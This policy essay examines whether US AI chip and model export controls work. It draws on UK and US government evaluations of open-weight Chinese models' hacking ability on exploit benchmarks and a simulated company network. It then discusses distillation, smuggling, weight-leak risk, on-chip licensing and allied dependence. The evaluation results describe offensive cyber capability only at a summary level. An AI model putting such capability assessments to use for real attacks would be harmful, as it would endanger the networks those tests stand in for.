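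For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, with five attempts at each. It also had models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

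The strongest open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On the short tasks it matched American models from four months earlier, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On the network it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025, so the gap has narrowed.

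AISI warns that the results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large advances that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later figure, from October, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the first open model to get a joint British and American assessment of this kind. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the assessment on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released the model and before it made the weights public.

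UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used "The Last Ones" and a public benchmark called ExploitBench. The benchmark contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model earns credit for each stage of turning a flaw into an attack. The most serious stage, arbitrary code execution, lets the attacker run any program on the target's computer.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
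|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network in 10 attempts | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. It did better than any earlier open model but was well behind the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

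The assessors called the results preliminary. They switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison was with versions ordinary customers can't use. Kimi K3's overall rating for hacking came from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the one complete attack suggests that Kimi K3 could attack a small, badly protected network once someone had given it access, but doesn't show that it could do the same to a well-defended one.

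### Why a short lag doesn't show that the controls failed

The lag shows how soon someone can build one open model that matches an older closed one. That takes much less computing power than China has. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train Kimi K2.5, about a eleventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. If 2,000 H100s ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the training would take

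5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (2,000 × 0.4 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 7.3 million seconds

or about 85 days. China has several hundred times that many chips, so a control that merely reduces its total can't prevent a training run of this size.

Some of those chips were legal when Chinese companies bought them. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. Other developers could rent chips abroad, which the United States did not generally restrict until November 2026. Both sources were gaps in the rules, so models that depended on them don't show whether a shortage of chips matters.

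There is also no measurement from before the controls for comparison. Epoch's earlier estimate, an average lag of three months, covers January 2023 to October 2025, so it starts after the first rules.

A chip shortage is more likely to limit a company's other work than its final training run. Before that run, developers do many smaller experiments to find out which methods work, and a company with fewer chips has to test fewer ideas or wait longer for results. The number of chips also limits how many people can use a finished model at once. Feith says leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named access to advanced chips as the main constraint on their ambitions.

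Chinese companies have adapted to the shortage. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes two techniques. One is to process many users' requests together, which gets more answers out of each chip but can make each user wait longer. The other is to read prompts on one group of chips and write answers on another, so each group does work that suits it. SemiAnalysis also reported that DeepSeek still ran most of its services on Western hardware, and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model.

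China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch. This is consistent with a limit on how many customers Chinese companies can serve, but low prices could explain much of the gap. AISI calculated that an attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Chinese developers can also get around some of the chip shortage by publishing their models' weights, because foreign companies can then run the models on their own chips. The developers can gain users and influence abroad without providing the computing power, although they give up much of the revenue.

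A short lag is a bigger problem for the controls' military aim than for their aim of keeping a commercial lead. An intelligence agency that wants to hack foreign networks may need only one capable model and enough chips to run it. A lead of four to seven months gives defenders some time to fix their systems, but it doesn't deny China the capability. If the aim is to keep Chinese companies from serving as many users or running as many experiments as American ones, the lag is very weak evidence of whether the controls are working.

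### What developers can copy without more chips

Chinese developers can also keep up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chip controls do not restrict it. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Chinese laboratories use distillation to stay close behind American ones and make up for their lack of computing power.

The saving can be large because the stronger model's developer has already paid to discover how to produce good answers. Suppose a company collects a million answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 2 billion tokens in all, and uses them once to train a model with 95 billion active parameters. By the usual estimate, that takes

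6 × (95 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations

Training the same model from scratch on 30 trillion tokens would take about 15,000 times as many. The company still has to do that basic training before distillation, which mainly saves the cost of developing skills such as reasoning and programming afterwards.

It is unclear how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. American developers can see suspicious patterns of use on their own services, but they can't see what a foreign company did with the answers. They also have a commercial reason to say that competitors copied them. Chinese developers have published their own efficient training methods, which could explain part of the short lag.

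The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also help explain why Kimi K3 was weak at hacking. American developers try to stop their public models from writing working exploits, so a company that learns from those models' answers would find few good examples. But Moonshot might just have spent less effort on hacking, which the assessment did not test.

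An American developer can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, blocking accounts that send unusually many questions, or hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning. A Chinese company can respond by spreading its questions across many accounts or buying access through a reseller. Even if the copying succeeds, the company is still short of chips for serving users, and it can't copy a stronger model until that model is available.

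## Does a small number of regulating governments leave a wide gap?

Few governments control exports of AI chips, but that alone does not leave a wide gap, because the United States claims authority over almost all advanced chips made outside China. Model weights are different because they are easy to copy. If a single holder loses or publishes them, every other user can get them. Chinese open-weight models already limit what controls on closed American models could achieve, although the best closed models are still ahead. Countries that depend on American AI have a separate complaint that the US government can cut them off without notice, and this complaint grew much stronger in June 2026.

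### Shares of supply

Legal texts confirm that two jurisdictions control AI chips by performance. How much they leave uncovered depends on where chips are made. Ansari reports that in 2023 TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated the manufacture of advanced logic chips, and fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometres. Because those factories use American tools and design software, the US foreign direct product rule covers most of their output. The main supply it can't stop in practice is Huawei's, and Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

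As a share of world supply, the coverage gap is roughly

gap = share outside control + (share under control × share that escapes)

Huawei's output gives about 4 per cent for the share outside control. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling, about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, can stand in for the share that escapes:

0.04 + (0.96 × 0.03) ≈ 0.07

The gap is then about 7 per cent. These inputs cover different years, and the smuggling estimate could be wrong by more than a factor of two, so this figure is only rough.

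If every other government copied the American chip rules, the 4 per cent would hardly change, because Huawei would still sell to Chinese buyers. The 3 per cent might fall, since customs officers in Malaysia or Singapore can stop shipments that American officers never see. More regulators would therefore help mainly with enforcement. That could still matter a great deal to China, where, by the same estimate, smuggled chips provide about a third of AI computing power.

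Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The US government can regulate these five companies directly, but they can still build data centres abroad and rent them to foreign customers.

Several of the largest remaining gaps come from American policy. The United States has approved H200 sales to China, lets Chinese companies rent chips in American data centres, and allows smaller rentals abroad. Controls by more governments would not close these gaps unless their rules were stricter than the American ones.

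The effectiveness of controls on chipmaking equipment depends more on which governments take part than on how many. The Dutch government alone can deny a Chinese factory extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, because only ASML makes them. If American and Japanese companies both make a type of equipment and only one of their governments bans its sale, the factory can still buy it from the other country.

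Relying on one regulator also makes the whole system depend on its decisions. When the United States reversed its H20 ban in 2025, no other government is known to have had a rule that would have kept the chip out of China. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented" and recommends several layers of control. That is a good reason not to rely on chip controls alone, but a control that some buyers evade can still reduce how many chips the rest obtain.

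### Why copying changes the calculation

Suppose 20 companies each hold an equal stock of chips and a copy of the same secret weights. If each company has a 2 per cent chance of losing everything it holds to a restricted user, the expected loss of chips is 2 per cent of the total stock.

For the weights, it matters whether even one copy escapes. The chance that a given company keeps its copy safe is 0.98, so the chance that at least one of the 20 loses its copy is

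1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 33%

The same level of security would keep 98 per cent of the chips with permitted users, on average, but leave a one-in-three chance that restricted users obtain the model.

This calculation assumes that a theft at one company doesn't change the chance of a theft at another. But companies use some of the same software and face some of the same attackers. If a single shared flaw were the only risk, either all 20 would lose their copies or none would, and the chance of an escape would be 2 per cent. If no two losses could happen together, it would be 40 per cent.

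The expected loss of chips is 2 per cent whether or not the losses are independent, but a shared flaw creates a 2 per cent chance of losing the entire stock at once.

| Hypothetical case | Expected loss of chips | Chance that at least one copy of the weights escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 holders, independent risks of 2% | 2% | 33% |
| The same, but about half of each holder's risk comes from a shared flaw | 2% | 19% |
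| The same, but all the risk comes from a shared flaw | 2% | 2% |
| 100 holders, independent risks of 2% | 2% | 87% |
| 20 holders, one of them in a country without controls and 50% likely to pass on what it holds | 4.4% | 66% |

The number of regulators matters more for weights than for chips. One uncontrolled holder raises the expected loss of chips by a few percentage points, but it doubles the chance that the weights leak. Adding holders makes a leak more likely even if each is as careful as the existing ones. A government that wants to protect weights should therefore limit how many organisations have a copy and focus mainly on the least secure. For chips, it should focus on the largest shipments.

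A stolen copy of a model loses value as better models appear. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor could match the stolen model after two years with about an eighth of the original computing power.

A thief also needs chips to run the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for serving Kimi K3. Smugglers have moved far larger quantities, so chip controls are unlikely to stop a government from running a stolen model, but they can limit how many people use it at once.

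### What open-weight models leave for a control to do

A control on closed weights loses much of its purpose if a developer in another country publishes an equally capable model. China is the leading source of open-weight models, and its proposed rules would still let developers publish large ones under automatic licences.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, describe two model releases as responses to the US government's order restricting Anthropic's models in June. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and run it, and advertised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The order may have influenced the timing and marketing of the releases, but Z.ai can't have trained its model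 overnight.

They also report that on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Those figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the Chinese share of the whole market is probably lower. Microsoft was also reportedly considering a version of DeepSeek hosted in the United States, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank.

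The US government could try to restrict Chinese open models at home, but this would not affect their use in other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski report that rumours of such a plan in July 2026 prompted a letter on behalf of 179 founders and companies, then a joint statement from a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. The coalition argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, were making the opposite case to policymakers that week. Each side would benefit commercially from the policy it supported.

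The main argument for still controlling closed weights is that the best closed models can do things open ones can't. In the British and American tests, only the closed models turned browser flaws into full attacks. A control could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, perhaps by the four to seven months that separate open models from closed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly argue that even if restricting model exports fails in the end, "it fails slowly".

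AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* is more doubtful that the difference is large. It says a Chinese model released in June may match Anthropic's Mythos at hacking and was reportedly trained on Chinese chips. If that model is GLM-5.2, the British tests do not support the comparison, because they put it several months behind American models.

### Strict controls or wide sales?

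David Feith argues for strict American controls in testimony published by the Hudson Institute. A developer with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems. He says that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, that the lead could reach 17 times by 2027, and that export controls deserve much of the credit. If he is right about scale, controls can be useful without perfect enforcement or many participating governments, because each chip kept out of China preserves some of the American lead.

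Supporters of wide sales, including David Sacks and Jeffrey Kessler, worry more about where foreign customers will go if they cannot buy American chips. Switching is expensive for customers who have written software for Nvidia's chips, and money spent on those chips does not fund Huawei's next design. Even BIS committed the United States to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes when it announced the November rule. AEI argues for American openness in AI more generally.

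The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule shows how restrictions can push friendly buyers away. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that countries with quotas might cooperate to build their own, less advanced AI systems and gradually escape American control. CSIS calculated that a quota of about 50,000 H100s would cover only about 22,000 of the newer B200s, so the limit would have tightened with each generation of chips. The rule also exempted published weights, which gave developers in those countries a reason to favour open models.

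Much of the disagreement is about whether dependence on American technology gives the United States lasting influence. Washington has leverage only if it might withhold the technology, but buyers who expect this have a reason to look for other suppliers. The case for sales is also stronger for Brazil or Malaysia than for China, whose government discouraged purchases of American chips even when Washington allowed them.

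### A common regime among supplier states

According to Ansari, Haydn Belfield proposes a secure chips treaty modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield would combine it with an international inspection agency, domestic regulation based on computing power, and an American-led partnership with allies to develop frontier AI.

A government would find it harder to abandon a common regime than a national rule. Suppliers would also be less likely to lose sales to competitors in countries with weaker controls. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers access to civilian nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. A chip agreement could similarly promise reliable supplies to buyers that accept inspections, a promise the American rules do not make.

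Because supply is concentrated, controls by a few governments are more practical than a treaty that needs nearly every country to join. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could cover most advanced chips and the machines that make them. The obstacle is political, since several of these governments have refused to adopt blanket restrictions on China. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because ordinary companies use AI chips for many more purposes than enriched uranium.

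### Checks built into the chips

Researchers have also proposed chips that can enforce rules after a sale. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie with thousands of small security circuits, each controlling an essential part of the processor. Each circuit has a usage allowance that decreases as the chip works, and a regulator can renew it with a cryptographically signed licence. Without renewal, the circuit eventually stops and the chip fails.

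The circuits would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them need at most

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so this is about 0.5 per cent of the chip. A milder proposal would cut an unlicensed chip's performance to 1 per cent of normal.

If such a system worked, a government could allow wider sales and still disable smuggled chips. The government would depend less on local customs officers, because the restriction would be built into the chip.

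Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions without an alternative push people towards smuggled chips, offshore providers and private copies, where nobody can supervise them. He would let developers publish weights and make open models safer through checks in the chips that run them, along with safety tests, inspections and legal liability. Open weights matter especially to countries with little computing power. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered chips suitable for AI.

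Researchers have not yet shown that these checks would work at the necessary scale. Ansari finds no working prototype of a secure on-chip meter, and the secure mode on the H100 does not yet support jobs that run on several chips. Existing chips would lack the new circuits, and some smaller open models can run on ordinary computers. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over normal internet connections, which would make limits on cluster size less effective.

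The political problem may be harder than the engineering one, because whoever issues the licences could switch off another country's computers. Some proposals would spread that power by requiring approval from several governments, but nobody has worked out the details.

### Safety rules instead of denial

Graylin and Rosenwasser would keep American models open to foreign users and regulate AI at home. They reject the claim that domestic rules would give China the lead, because China regulates AI too. By the end of 2025, Chinese developers had registered more than 700 generative AI models, and any service for the public must first pass a security assessment. The June order convinced others that export controls were a poor substitute for safety law. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that without a federal law, the government has to resort to "ad hoc legal contortions".

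The case for safety rules is strongest for models that American companies develop and sell at home, because export controls don't reach them. Such rules could require tests before release and apply equally to every developer. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, said in DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) that safety "cannot depend on a single firm's goodwill on a given week".

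One country's safety rules cannot bind a developer abroad or stop a foreign army from using a downloaded model. China's rules focus on services for the public and include political censorship, so they do not show that China would accept limits on military AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models as evidence that chip controls have backfired. A small gap is weak evidence of that, because matching one older model takes relatively few chips.

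A government can combine safety rules with export controls, because they address different risks. But for models like Fable, it has to choose whether to deal with a dangerous release by requiring tests and safeguards for everyone or by excluding foreigners.

### The complaint from dependent states

The June order made a theoretical risk real for allied governments. French President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch", according to DW. Britain asked for an exemption, and the United States refused. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that even the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access and the EU had to negotiate with the White House to get it back.

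In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis disputes the popular description of the order as a "kill switch" against Europe. He says the United States may have had a legitimate security concern or may have overreacted, but did not deliberately target its allies. The shutdown also affected Americans, which supports his view. But his view does not answer the complaint about dependence, because a hospital or bank that loses a model has the same problem whatever the motive.

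Switching to Chinese models would not remove that dependence entirely. Woodward and Rogoyski warned in August that China could restrict future releases too, and China's October proposal to license large models made the warning more concrete. A country that has already downloaded the weights can keep using them, but it may not get the next version.

Most countries can't realistically train their own leading models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts. The EU plans four or five sites with around 100,000 chips each, but it will have to import the chips, so a European data centre built to avoid relying on American models would still depend on American chip policy.

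Pooling resources would make larger projects affordable. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested that the EU share computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026).

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a cheaper form of protection for countries that can't compete at the frontier. A government would store the weights of open models and keep enough domestic computing power to run them for essential services. They estimate this would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Important organisations would also use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and regularly test whether they could switch.

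Governments can also try to secure access through diplomacy. At the G7 summit in June, Macron and other leaders discussed access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski want producer countries to publish their criteria for restrictions, consult allies in advance and keep access open for cyber defenders. Such commitments would help, but a government in a crisis might still break them.

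Satellite navigation gives some reason to doubt that promises alone will satisfy allies. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States. Frontier AI may be harder to duplicate because a leading model soon needs a more expensive successor, while a satellite network can provide much the same service for years.

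### COCOM and the encryption controls of the 1990s

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on technology exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). COCOM is the closest precedent for a common regime among suppliers, and it shows that allies can jointly restrict civilian technology with military uses for decades.

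COCOM's members agreed on the main target, but many American allies today refuse to write export controls against China alone. China is also a much more important customer for Western technology companies than the Soviet bloc was. The foreign direct product rule lets the United States act without the agreement that COCOM needed, but using it makes allies less willing to cooperate. COCOM is a poor guide to controls on hosted models because it covered machines and technical information, while the June order restricted access to a running service.

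US encryption controls are a better comparison for open-weight models. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Academic publications and open-source software spread the methods anyway, companies pressed for change, and the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. Once people abroad can download a program or a set of weights, requiring an export licence has little effect.

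The comparison with encryption is weaker for closed models. Skilled programmers could write encryption software from published methods and run it on an ordinary computer. Building a leading AI model takes a huge number of chips and expertise that developers do not fully publish, and its weights can stay secret if the developer protects them. The comparison barely applies to chips, since a buyer can't copy an H100 or send it over the internet.
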